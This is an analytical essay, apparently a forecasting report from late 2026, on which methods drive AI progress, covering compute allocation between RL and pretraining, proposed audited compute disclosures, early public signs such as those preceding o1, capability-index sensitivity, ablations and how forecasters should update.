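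Suppose a company's compute quadruples in a year, from 100 units to 400, while RL's share falls from 50% to 30%. RL compute still rises 2.4-fold, from 50 units to 120, so the falling share doesn't necessarily mean the company is losing interest in RL. If the gain from RL depends on the logarithm of compute, the company still gets 63% of the gain it would have got by keeping RL at half of the total, because ln 2.4 is 63% of ln 4.

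OpenAI's accounts seem to contain a real case. Epoch AI reports a projection of about $9 billion for its R&D compute in 2025, and a later Epoch AI analysis says that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on all compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. With the $19 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on R&D compute in 2026, these figures give a rough series:

| Year | R&D compute | All compute | R&D share |
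|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $5 billion | $6.8 billion | 74% |
| 2025 | $9 billion | About $17 billion | About 54% |
| 2026 | $19 billion | About $50 billion | About 38% |

R&D spending almost quadrupled, but its share of total spending roughly halved. The figures mix estimates, projections and commitments from different dates, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but total spending clearly grew much faster than R&D spending.

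Final training runs can also use less compute while research uses more. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks its total development compute, including experiments, was probably higher. Someone who tracked only the training compute of released models would have concluded that OpenAI was devoting less compute to progress.

Spending growth is an imperfect measure of compute growth because prices change. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025, according to the investment research firm Sacra. This 4.3-fold rise is close to the fourfold yearly growth that Josh You found over a longer period. But the ratio of Anthropic's quarterly revenue to this spending fell from 2.08 to 1.72 between the second and third quarters, which the company attributed mainly to $5 billion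 of short-term compute at higher prices. The number of chips Anthropic uses therefore probably grew more slowly than its spending.

### Anthropic's one-week snapshot

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic on 17 September 2026, includes figures on how the company used its compute from 13 to 20 July. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reports that about 6% of R&D compute went to safety research, and that the share was about 12% when Anthropic counted only R&D done with AI.

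The 12% figure has also been reported with a different meaning. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* says that AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute. That would directly measure how much compute AI researchers use, whereas the figure in IT之家's version only describes what they work on. IT之家's version is more credible because it explains what Anthropic counted as safety research.

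On that reading, the two percentages still set an upper limit on AI-driven research's share of all R&D compute. If that share was x, AI-driven safety work used 0.12x, which can't exceed the 6% that went to safety in total. So x was at most about half, and it could have been far less.

Anthropic calls its safety percentages conservative. They leave out work that makes models both safer and more capable, and the compute for safety classifiers, which check for dangerous uses. Anthropic also says that safety research often needs less compute than training frontier models, so a share of compute doesn't measure effort.

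AI's share of research tasks is also weak evidence of how compute is divided, because writing a training program and running it for a month can each count as one task. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic calculated this from a sample of about 15,000 tasks, which another copy of Claude helped to grade.

A single week is also a short sample. If a company devotes 40% of its research chips to a large pretraining run for three months a year, the annual average is 10%, but a weekly snapshot shows either 40% or 0%. Neither of Anthropic's percentages separates pretraining from RL or experiments, so they don't show which method the company was relying on.

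### One workload under several headings

Even with complete records, a company would have to decide how to classify each use of compute. In RL, generating the attempts is inference, and only the updates to the weights are training. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it. But if generation runs at 5% of a chip's maximum speed and training at 30%, generation takes two thirds of the chip time. A report that divided compute into "training" and "inference" could count most of an RL run as inference.

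Synthetic data is just as awkward. Suppose a company uses 30 units of compute to pretrain a model, 20 to rewrite text for pretraining, 30 to generate RL attempts and 20 to update the weights from them. There are at least three reasonable ways to report this:

| Method of accounting | Reported split |
|---|---|
| By the stage it serves | Pretraining 50%, RL 50% |
| By the type of computation | Training 50%, inference 50% |
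| With data generation as its own category | Pretraining 30%, RL 20%, data generation 50% |

RL's share is 50% in one account and 20% in another, although the company did the same thing in both. Some of the data also serves more than one stage of training. Kourabi and Patel report that developers keep records of RL attempts and use them in earlier training stages of later models.

Customer demand also affects the split. Epoch AI says that Anthropic moved to secure more compute because demand for its models was growing quickly. If a product becomes popular, serving its users takes a larger share of the company's compute, regardless of the company's view of RL. Counting chips by owner is also misleading, because SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

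The most serious problem is that a method can drive progress without using much compute, as reasoning training did. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumed that the RL behind OpenAI's first reasoning models took between 1% and 30% of their base models' compute, but o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Someone who judged methods by their share of compute in late 2024 would have dismissed the most important one. Rewriting text for pretraining also takes little compute.

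AI research labour could look small in the same way. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of future AI progress, projects that a leading company in 2027 will concentrate on automating research but use only 5% to 10% of its compute to run the AI systems that do the research. Their experiments would take 35% and synthetic data 20%. Counting only the compute used to run these systems would greatly understate how much the company depended on them.

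### What a useful disclosure would contain

In November 2026, several researchers proposed that AI companies regularly publish how they use their compute and that outside auditors check the figures. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan for slowing AI development needs something like this. Anthropic has called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

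*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the most detailed design. A company would log every job on its chips, with the chip type, the time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, it would also record the code and data, which AI agent started the job and which other jobs the job started. For customer requests, it would record whether the output later went into training. It would then convert all chip-hours to a common unit, such as equivalent hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, and sort the jobs into categories.

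In an invented example, capabilities R&D takes 64% of compute, serving customers 19%, idle chips 7%, safety classifiers 4% and R&D that doesn't improve capabilities another 4%. The remaining 2% serves customers but also produces text that the company trains on. Dean and Larsen count that 2% as capabilities compute, for a total of 66%.

The company might publish such a breakdown every two weeks, along with its method, its conversion rates between chips and an estimate of its errors. It would also describe perhaps 30 of the projects it had classed as non-capabilities work, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If 10% of the compute in that category were really improving capabilities, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96% of the time. At 2%, the chance would fall to 45%. The auditor would still have to recognise that the project was improving capabilities.

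Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. That is accurate enough to check the kind of slowdown they illustrate, in which capabilities work falls from 66% of compute to 20%, but it may not be accurate enough to interpret a change of a few percentage points in RL's share.

Their categories serve a different purpose from identifying drivers. "Capabilities R&D" combines pretraining, RL, data generation and experiments, and Dean and Larsen put RL attempts under "internal inference", together with coding agents and evaluations. But the logs would contain much of the information needed for a finer breakdown. To show which methods a company was relying on, it could publish:

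- total compute in a common unit, so that readers can calculate amounts as well as shares;
- pretraining and RL compute for final runs, with RL divided into generating attempts and updating weights;
- experiments, sorted by the method they test;
- synthetic data, sorted by the stage that uses it;
- the compute that runs AI researchers, separately from the compute for their experiments.

Quarterly or yearly averages would be more useful than two-week figures, because large training runs start and stop. The company would also need to keep its definitions fixed, or recalculate the old figures whenever it changed a definition.

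Companies might resist this much detail, since competitors could learn from it which methods look promising. The extra detail would also create many more borderline cases. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) argues that the boundary between capabilities work and other work is too fuzzy for a perfect classification. The paper prefers counting too much as capabilities work to counting too little, and it treats activities that use very little compute as negligible.

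Ignoring small uses of compute makes sense when the goal is to limit AI development, because a rule that covers the large uses will cover most of the experiments. But it could mean missing a new driver of AI progress, since a method like reasoning training starts out small. A company could address this by listing any method whose compute had grown, say, tenfold in a year, however small its share, and by publishing how much each method improved the model in tests that held everything else constant.

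## What early signs would show that a new driver is taking over?

Developers rarely publish tests that isolate the effect of one method, so outsiders rely on indirect signs, most of which fit several explanations. For example, pretraining loss could fall because of better human text, synthetic text or an algorithm that an AI system found.

### What each candidate predicts

In this table, a candidate dominates if it adds more to capability than any other. The readings are for early December 2026.

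| Candidate | What must be true if it dominates | Earliest public sign | Present reading | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Capability rises as loss falls, with RL unchanged | Loss falls faster at several companies | Loss falling fast, indices steady | One company catching up after failed runs |
| Training environments | Scores on unfamiliar kinds of task rise as developers add environments | Gains on unseen tasks in small models | Shown mainly in small models | Tests that resemble the training tasks |
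| Learning from use | At equal compute, models trained on more usage data improve faster | Unusually large gains on the tasks users bring most often | Small gains within products | Happier users but no gain on outside tests |
| Continual learning | Scores rise with time in use, and old skills survive | An experienced copy beats a fresh copy of the same model | Modest gains from notes | Frequent updates by the developer |
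| Synthetic data | Models keep improving on a fixed stock of human text | Scaling curves on fixed text that don't flatten | Rewriting helps small models | A student copying a stronger teacher |
| Video and robotics data | Training on it improves written reasoning, coding or research | A model trained on text and video beats a text-only model on written tasks | No sign beyond visual and physical tasks | Better robots or more realistic video |
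| AI research | Research output rises faster than staff and compute explain | Algorithmic efficiency speeds up without matching growth in either | Probably contributing at Anthropic, share disputed | More code, or a late start on RL |

For environments, it is hard to find test tasks that developers haven't trained for. WeirdML may be one of the better tests to watch, because its scores didn't accelerate when mathematics and coding scores did. If WeirdML scores began to rise as quickly as the others, that would be good evidence that training now transfers more widely.

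Continual learning may already have had a false alarm. In February 2026, xAI launched a test version of Grok with a "rapid learning" design and said the model would improve every week. *AGI Progress Journal* noted at the time that xAI had published no benchmark results. Even if scores had risen, the improvement could have come from engineers retraining the model each week, as Cursor does every few hours. To show continual learning, xAI would have had to compare a copy that had been working for months with a fresh copy of the same version.

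For AI research, a forecaster first has to estimate how much progress to expect from staff and compute alone. Suppose a company's research staff grows 1.5-fold and its compute for experiments grows fourfold. By the earlier formula for the speed of research, its research should go about 2.3 times as fast (1.5^0.55 × 4^0.45). If algorithmic efficiency actually improves three times as fast as before, something else must account for the remaining factor of 1.29. AI assistance could account for it by making each researcher about 1.6 times as productive. This is probably an underestimate if ideas are getting harder to find. Outsiders can estimate a company's headcount fairly well, but not its algorithmic efficiency or its compute for experiments.

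### Which signs come first?

The earliest sign is usually a scaling curve from small experiments, which shows a method improving steadily as researchers add compute or data. Such a curve can appear years before a leading company uses the method, but most methods with a promising curve never have much effect at the frontier.

Hiring and purchases come next. Because they cost money, they show what a company expects to work, though not whether it will. Compute allocation is stronger evidence because it shows what a company is actually doing, but companies rarely publish it.

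Internal models provide the first direct evidence that a method works at full scale. Kaplan notes that loss can be used to forecast a model's strength, so a developer may have a good idea of it before RL begins. But the developer can't tell from loss which skills will improve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk quoted by Mowshowitz, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's curve.

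Anyone can test a model once it is released, but the developer has usually changed several things at once. Broad indices would be the last to show a new driver, because establishing a new trend takes several released models.

### Would these signs have revealed o1?

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. These were some of the main public signs beforehand:

| Date | Sign | Time before o1-preview |
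|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | OpenAI trains a "verifier" to pick the best of many solutions to school mathematics problems | Almost 3 years |
| May 2023 | OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* finds that a verifier trained to check each step picks correct solutions more often than one trained only on final answers | 15 months |
| July 2023 | OpenAI hires Noam Brown, known for AI that plans ahead in poker, who says he will try to make such methods general | 14 months |
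| November 2023 | Reuters reports on Q*, an internal OpenAI project that could solve school mathematics problems | 10 months |
| July 2024 | Reuters reports on Strawberry, an OpenAI project on reasoning | 2 months |
| July 2024 | *Large Language Monkeys* raises a model's success rate on software repairs from 15.9% to 56% by allowing 250 attempts instead of one | 6 weeks |
| August 2024 | Snell and colleagues find that extra inference compute can let a small model beat one 14 times larger on some problems | 5 weeks |
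| August 2024 | The Information reports that OpenAI may release Strawberry in the autumn | 2 weeks |

The signs mostly appeared in the expected order, with small-scale results first, then a notable hire, then reports of internal models, and finally the release. Compute allocation gave no public warning, because OpenAI published nothing about it and the RL stage was probably too small to stand out anyway.

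By August 2024, a careful reader could have expected OpenAI to release a model that used more computation on each problem, but it would have been much harder to predict how the model would be trained or how it would work. The work on verifiers suggested that developers would reward each correct step, and many people guessed from the name Q* that OpenAI was using a tree search, which explores many possible next steps. In January 2025, DeepSeek's report on R1 listed step-by-step rewards and a form of tree search as unsuccessful attempts. R1 instead learned mainly from rewards for correct final answers. DeepSeek added that its failures didn't prove the other methods couldn't work.

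The same kinds of signs also appeared for ideas that had less effect. The press reported on Orion, OpenAI's next very large model, as well as on Strawberry. Orion became GPT-4.5, and reasoning models soon overtook it. In December 2023, Mamba, a network design that matched Transformers twice its size, had small-scale curves that looked excellent. Some later models combine Mamba-style layers with attention, but AI progress did not visibly speed up.

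The table also leaves out most of the signs that led nowhere, because it lists only those that look relevant now that o1 exists. To find out how reliable such signs are, a forecaster would have to collect every equally promising curve, hire and leak from 2021 to 2024 and count how many led to a new driver, which was probably a small proportion.

When OpenAI released o1-preview, the change was clear on a narrow test. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of problems on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and that the full version of o1 solved 74%. The change was much less clear on Epoch AI's broad index, where o1-preview scored 135.8 and o1-mini 136.6. Both scores were within the 90% prediction band for non-reasoning models, which extended to 137.7 around a trend of about 132.6. The full o1, released in December, scored 142.7, well above the band's upper limit, which was 139.2 by then.

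The index therefore took three months to produce a clear outlier. Even that figure relies on hindsight, because Epoch AI fitted the old trend using models released up to February 2025. Showing that the trend itself had changed took much longer, because Epoch AI's analysis reporting a lasting acceleration used results up to November 2025, 14 months after o1-preview.

### How slowly does an index reveal a change?

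Suppose progress speeds up from 6 to 14 ECI points a year. The new trend then pulls away from the old one by 8 points a year. The 90% confidence intervals for the best models of 2026 are about 5 or 6 points wide. GPT-5.4 Pro's, for example, runs from 156.1 to 161.2. The gap reaches 5 points after

5 / (14 − 6) = 0.625 years, or 7.5 months.

A smaller change takes longer to show. If progress sped up by 3 points a year, the gap would take 20 months to reach 5 points. If a new driver added 8 points a year while an old one's contribution fell by the same amount, the index would never show the switch.

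The 7.5 months is also optimistic, because forecasts become less certain further ahead. On 9 June 2026, the upper limit of Epoch AI's band for the next record-setting model was 4.95 points above the current trend line, and that gap grows by about 2.6 points a year. If progress had sped up by another 8 points a year on that date, the new trend would rise above the band after 4.95 / (8 − 2.6) = 0.92 years, or about 11 months.

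Gaps between releases add to the delay. In Epoch AI's data, 13 reasoning models set a record between September 2024 and June 2026. They came 53 days apart on average, and the longest gap was 104 days. Claude Fable 5 set the last record on 9 June, and no model had beaten it by 13 August, when the data end. Over those nine weeks, the trend line rose by 2.5 points. The pause could have been the start of a slowdown or an ordinary gap between releases, and the index couldn't show which.

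An index of the best available models can also miss a new driver at a company that is behind. Suppose a company is 4 points behind the leader, and both improve by 14 points a year. If the company then finds a method that raises its rate to 22, it will take six months to catch up, and the index won't rise any faster until then. According to nostalgebraist, the overall acceleration of 2024 came from a single company, OpenAI. Separate curves for each company would show some changes earlier, but they would be noisier because each contains fewer models.

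A change can take longer to detect when models aren't released. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 without releasing it to the public, and Epoch AI's September data contain no score for it. Anthropic published its own scores for the model, but a single model isn't enough to distinguish a jump from a faster trend. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up 1.86-fold if the trend broke at Opus 4.5, and 4.28-fold if it broke one model later, at Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back near the old trend.

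Scores from later internal models helped, but did not settle whether Anthropic's progress had jumped, sped up, or both. METR had argued against a jump alone. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of the scores in several ways and found that the data fit quite well if Mythos brought a jump and progress after it was 1.63 times as fast as before. A forecaster who expects the jump to be a one-off would predict much slower progress than one who attributes the whole rise to a faster trend.

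OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in about February 2026, which provides a current test of how quickly an index responds. If the faster fall had added 8 points a year to overall progress, the frontier should have been more than 6 points above its old trend by early December. But on 5 December METR researchers reported no matching break in either the ECI or METR's own capability index, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

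The researchers suggest that a model's score depends both on its base model and on how well it uses extra output tokens. If so, OpenAI's models from before 2026 gained mainly from using tokens better, and later ones gained more from better pretraining, with little change in the total gain. This is only a hypothesis, and a 6-point gap is close to the smallest that an index can detect. Still, the lack of a break in the trend is some evidence that gains from better pretraining have so far partly replaced other gains instead of adding to them.

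Indices may also be getting less sensitive. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Anthropic reports that METR could say only that Mythos Preview works for "at least" 16 hours, which is near the limit of what its tasks can measure.

### Removing one input at a time

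The strongest test of a driver is an ablation, in which a developer retrains the model without one ingredient and keeps everything else the same. If the score drops a lot, the ingredient mattered.

One ablation may not be enough, because ingredients can depend on each other. Suppose a model scores 130 with last year's pretraining and RL. Better pretraining alone raises the score to 134, better RL alone raises it to 136, and both together raise it to 144. Removing the better pretraining from the final model lowers the score by 8 points, and removing the better RL lowers it by 10. These losses add up to 18 points, more than the total gain of 14, so they can't be treated as shares of progress. Training all four versions shows that 4 points came from pretraining alone, 6 from RL alone and 4 from combining them.

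The developer also has to decide what to do with the compute it frees by removing RL. If it leaves that compute unused, the test measures what RL adds. Using it for more pretraining instead would show how much better RL is than extra pretraining, which is more relevant to the developer's next decision.

Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026) ran a small-scale experiment of this kind in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained models on different combinations of public training text and public model recipes from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 operations. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because comparing loss would have been unfair to models trained on different text. Better data had the same effect as 12 times more compute, and better recipes the same effect as 3.7 times more. The two effects were mostly independent, since adding them together explained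 88% of the variation in scores.

The result may not apply to leading models, which use around ten million times as much compute. Patel and Han point out that small models have little capacity and so benefit more from carefully chosen text. Many recipe improvements also matter mainly because they make very large training runs possible, a benefit that small-model experiments can't measure.

Only developers can run this test at full scale. By the earlier estimate, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $225 million, so training all four versions would cost about $900 million. A developer would normally run the test on smaller models, but outsiders would still lack the developer's training text, environments and records of use. Sometimes a developer's releases happen to approximate an ablation, as with GPT-4o and o1, which had the same pretraining loss but very different scores.

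Outsiders can test inference compute and memory much more easily than pretraining data or environments, because they can remove what a model uses after training. They can turn off reasoning, limit output tokens, erase notes from earlier tasks or go back to an older harness.

Experiments can also vary the AI system that researchers use. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because the assignment was random, the model probably caused the difference. But the study covers only one task, which has a clear numerical goal, and it doesn't compare either system with unaided work.

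To measure how much AI contributes to its overall progress, a company could take AI tools away from randomly chosen research teams for a month. The company would lose research time, and people used to AI might do worse without it than if they had never had it. The company would also have to let outsiders see the results. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access to its internal data, but METR has already had extensive access and found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so access to a company's records can't replace an experiment designed to distinguish between them.

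## How could forecasters anticipate the switch?

A forecast about what will drive AI progress can go wrong in two ways. The forecaster may misjudge how much further a known method can go, or may judge that correctly but fail to consider that another method could take over. Better evidence about the known method would help with only the first mistake.

### How did earlier forecasts do?

In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI wrote that progress in reasoning models might slow once growth in RL compute slowed, perhaps within a year, though better data and algorithms might keep it going. What he wrote about compute soon looked right for at least one company, because xAI said in July that it had run RL for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining. But in data up to September 2026, the best reasoning models were still gaining 14 ECI points a year.

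Anyone who read the post as a forecast of overall progress would have made the second mistake, because OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster around February 2026, shortly before the slowdown was due. Outsiders still can't tell whether the returns from RL compute had fallen by then.

Dwarkesh Patel was more sceptical. His *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that optimists use the prestige of pretraining, which had a clean trend across many orders of magnitude, to justify their hopes for RL, which had no such public trend. He expected companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but thought the human-level version might take another 5 to 10 years. xAI made such a release in February 2026. Patel also dismissed the idea that AI systems without a child's ability to learn could automate AI research.

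By November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel had changed his mind about automated research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Part of the evidence is how heavily companies now use AI. Among OpenAI's researchers, the top tenth of users used about $1,000 worth of internal coding agents a day in early summer and more than $7,000 worth by the end of August.

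The main argument comes from mathematics, where AI systems have solved famous problems by persisting and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, without posing deep new questions. Dwarkesh Patel thinks this approach suits AI research even better than mathematics, because a company mostly cares whether a training method works, not why.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still maintains that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. So he has kept much of his view of existing methods but changed his mind about a driver he had considered and rejected. The change doesn't prove that the December essay was wrong, since his new forecast could itself be wrong.

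Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, listed AI research as a possible driver of progress but may have underestimated its effect. In April 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI tools made engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as productive, but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected progress to be 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast for the year, whereas METR's estimate for Anthropic in October was about 2 times.

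The two figures measure different things, because METR's includes every cause of the speed-up. If AI caused 80% of the extra progress, Anthropic would have moved at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI's effect was a factor of 2/1.2, or 1.67. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found a speed-up of 1.4 when it included all developers' models. With the same 80% share, that reduces AI's factor to 1.30. Using METR's speed-up of 2 and Tadepalli's 44% share for AI gives 1.28. Greenblatt's forecast therefore doesn't match the result from METR's central estimate, but it fits the two lower results. In the same April essay, Greenblatt correctly expected better pretraining to contribute a lot to OpenAI's next model.

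The broadest review is Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which covers 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

Todd was right about what would drive progress but underestimated its speed. In March 2025, Todd argued that pretraining, RL, inference compute and agent software would all keep working through 2028, and so far they have. In August 2025, Todd forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

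Todd gives two main reasons. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose numbers halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread how benchmark scores grow. If a score doubles every six months, it goes from 2% to 4%, 8%, 16% and 32% in two years. Someone who assumes it will keep gaining two points every six months would expect only 10%.

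Forecasters were furthest off on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions, was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027, partly from expecting a bigger gap between hard problems with known answers and truly new ones. Todd underestimated how far existing methods would go.

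According to a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), the forecasts for software engineering that Ajeya Cotra made on 14 January similarly looked much too conservative a month later.

Almost all of these errors were underestimates of progress, but few of them were independent. The forecasts cover the same 18 months of unusually fast progress, so one surprise could have caused most of the errors. A forecaster who responds by doubling every estimate could be just as wrong in the next period.

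### Weighing several drivers at once

A forecaster can allow for a change of driver without betting on a particular one. One way is to choose a period, list what might dominate it, and give each possibility a probability and a growth rate. The list needs an entry for methods that nobody has identified yet, and one for the chance that existing methods fade and nothing replaces them. These numbers are only illustrative:

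| What dominates in 2027 and 2028 | Chance | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|
| RL and training environments | 30% | 14 |
| Pretraining, including synthetic data | 20% | 14 |
| AI doing AI research | 15% | 28 |
| Continual learning | 5% | 28 |
| Something else | 10% | 28 |
| Existing methods fade without a replacement | 20% | 6 |

The 14 is the recent pace of the best reasoning models, the 6 is the pace of non-reasoning models, and the 28 is double the recent pace.

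The three new possibilities have a combined chance of 30%. The historical rate of change provides a rough check. The main driver has changed about once in the six and a half years since GPT-3, from pretraining to reasoning training, which implies about a 26% chance of at least one change in two years. One event is too few to estimate the rate precisely, so anything from 10% to 50% would be defensible.

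The growth rates are just as uncertain. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, uses the speed-up in coding as one of three inputs to a simple forecasting model. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate of the speed-up was 2x, but the evidence behind that estimate ranged from 1.04x in a METR study to 4x in a survey of Anthropic's staff.

Taken together, the table gives a 50% chance of 14 points a year, 20% of 6 and 30% of 28. The mean is

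0.5 × 14 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 28 = 16.6.

None of the entries predicts a rise of 16.6 points a year. They imply that the index would rise by 12, 28 or 56 points over two years, so a plan for a rise of 33 might suit none of those outcomes.

The mean rate is also a poor guide to timing. At 16.6 points a year, a gain of 20 points, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, would take 14.5 months. The same gain would take about 9 months in the fast case, 17 in the middle case and 40 in the slow case, with a weighted average of 19 months. Someone preparing safety measures for models of that strength would care most about the 9-month case.

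### Updating on a sign

Suppose OpenAI publishes scores for its internal models in spring 2027, and they have been rising twice as fast as before. The forecaster asks how likely this news would be at each pace. It might have a 60% chance in the fast case, but a 20% chance in the middle case, because OpenAI could have had one exceptional model, and a 10% chance in the slow case. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the sign, then divides by the total, here 30%:

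| ECI points a year | Before | Chance of the sign | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 10% | 2% | 7% |
| 14 | 50% | 20% | 10% | 33% |
| 28 | 30% | 60% | 18% | 60% |

The fast case is now the most likely, and the mean rises to 21.9 points a year.

An analyst might then convert OpenAI's scores to Epoch AI's scale and report that progress has doubled on that index too. Treating this as independent evidence and applying the same percentages again would raise the probability of the fast case from 60% to 83%. But the conversion uses the same scores, so it would show the same doubling whatever the true pace of progress, and the probability should stay at 60%. If the analyst had added a few new benchmarks, the result would justify a small further update.

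This kind of confusion has already happened. In spring 2026, Todd compared Claude Mythos Preview with the trend on what looked like two separate indices. One showed the model on trend, and the other showed about six months of progress in two months. A reader pointed out that both charts used the same Anthropic scores, which one chart had converted to Epoch AI's scale. The charts disagreed in this case, but if they had agreed, readers could easily have mistaken them for two independent pieces of evidence.

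Forecasters can also double-count expert opinion. In November 2026, Cotra, Mowshowitz and Dwarkesh Patel all wrote about fast AI-driven progress and relied partly on METR's report. Their essays add arguments and some other data, but a forecaster who has already updated on METR's report shouldn't count it again when reading them.

### Questions worth asking

Forecasting questions force people to say in advance which results would change their minds. These five cover overall progress and four possible drivers or signs:

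- How many points will separate the best ECI score among models released by the end of 2026 from the best among those released by the end of 2027? Take both from the version of Epoch AI's public data available on 31 January 2028. The possible answers are under 10, 10 to 21, and over 21.
- Will a single straight line still predict WeirdML V2 scores better than faster-growing curves? Rerun the six-month test in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* on 31 January 2028, using its best-on-release data for models out by the end of 2027.
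- Will OpenAI report a pretraining loss of 0.70 or lower by 31 December 2027? The source is OpenAI's own publications, and the loss must be on the same private code as the 2026 figures. Cancel the question if OpenAI changes the test or publishes no new results.
- Will Anthropic announce by 30 June 2027 that it has met the "dramatically accelerated progress" threshold in its July 2026 safety policy? The source is a company publication or a filing with financial regulators.
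- Will a system that updates its own weights reach a normalised gain of 50% on Continual Learning Bench? Use Snorkel AI's public leaderboard on 31 December 2027.

The cut-offs in the ECI question are the midpoints between 6, 14 and 28, so the answer would show which of those three paces fits best. It would also help distinguish between forecasters who disagree about the longer term. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, so a year of ordinary progress should change his estimate a lot and Erdil's very little.

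The Anthropic threshold is useful because it covers both the speed of AI progress and its cause. According to Cotra, progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI automation must be a plausible reason for the speedup. Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. The answer to the question therefore also depends on how willing the company is to announce that it has met the threshold.

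Vague wording can ruin a good forecasting question. *AI and Its Consequences* gave a 60% chance that AI would "meaningfully outperform" most trained humans at geopolitical forecasting by November 2026. The resolution terms make this more concrete by counting a lower Brier score (a measure of forecasting error) than platforms such as Metaculus. But they don't specify how large the sample of questions must be or who chooses it.

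In a related survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would be a threefold acceleration. The median forecast was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. The forecast period is still open, but the question would be hard to resolve because a hypothetical panel of experts would have to judge when two very different models are equally capable.

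METR also asked how certain results would change these estimates. If AI systems did better than human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median would rise from 8% to 18%, while the experts' would hardly move. High scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would barely change either group's estimates, since many forecasters already expected them by 2027. The best questions are therefore about results that one group expects and the other doesn't.

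The Forecasting Research Institute also runs LEAP, a panel that Todd joined in August 2025. Its questions are detailed, but some have quickly become less useful. For example, a FrontierMath forecast for 2030 is at 94%, so it no longer helps distinguish between possible drivers of AI progress.

### If compute grows more slowly

All the growth rates in the table assume that developers keep adding compute quickly. Whitfill and colleagues modelled what would happen to METR's time horizon if they didn't. In their model, training compute improves a model directly, and compute for experiments determines how fast algorithms improve. If both kinds of compute grow together, then

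growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research and training compute,

where c is a constant estimated from OpenAI's record. If compute growth halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

OpenAI's own spending projections imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. On that path, AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. An 80% success rate would come seven years later than the old trend implies.

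The relationship held up fairly well in two families of open models, but the forecast has two weaknesses. It assumes that the time horizon grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, whereas Epoch AI found that its growth sped up in October 2024. The main model also treats compute as the only input to finding better algorithms, which rules out a software-only intelligence explosion. The forecast is most useful for cases where AI research labour doesn't become a major driver.

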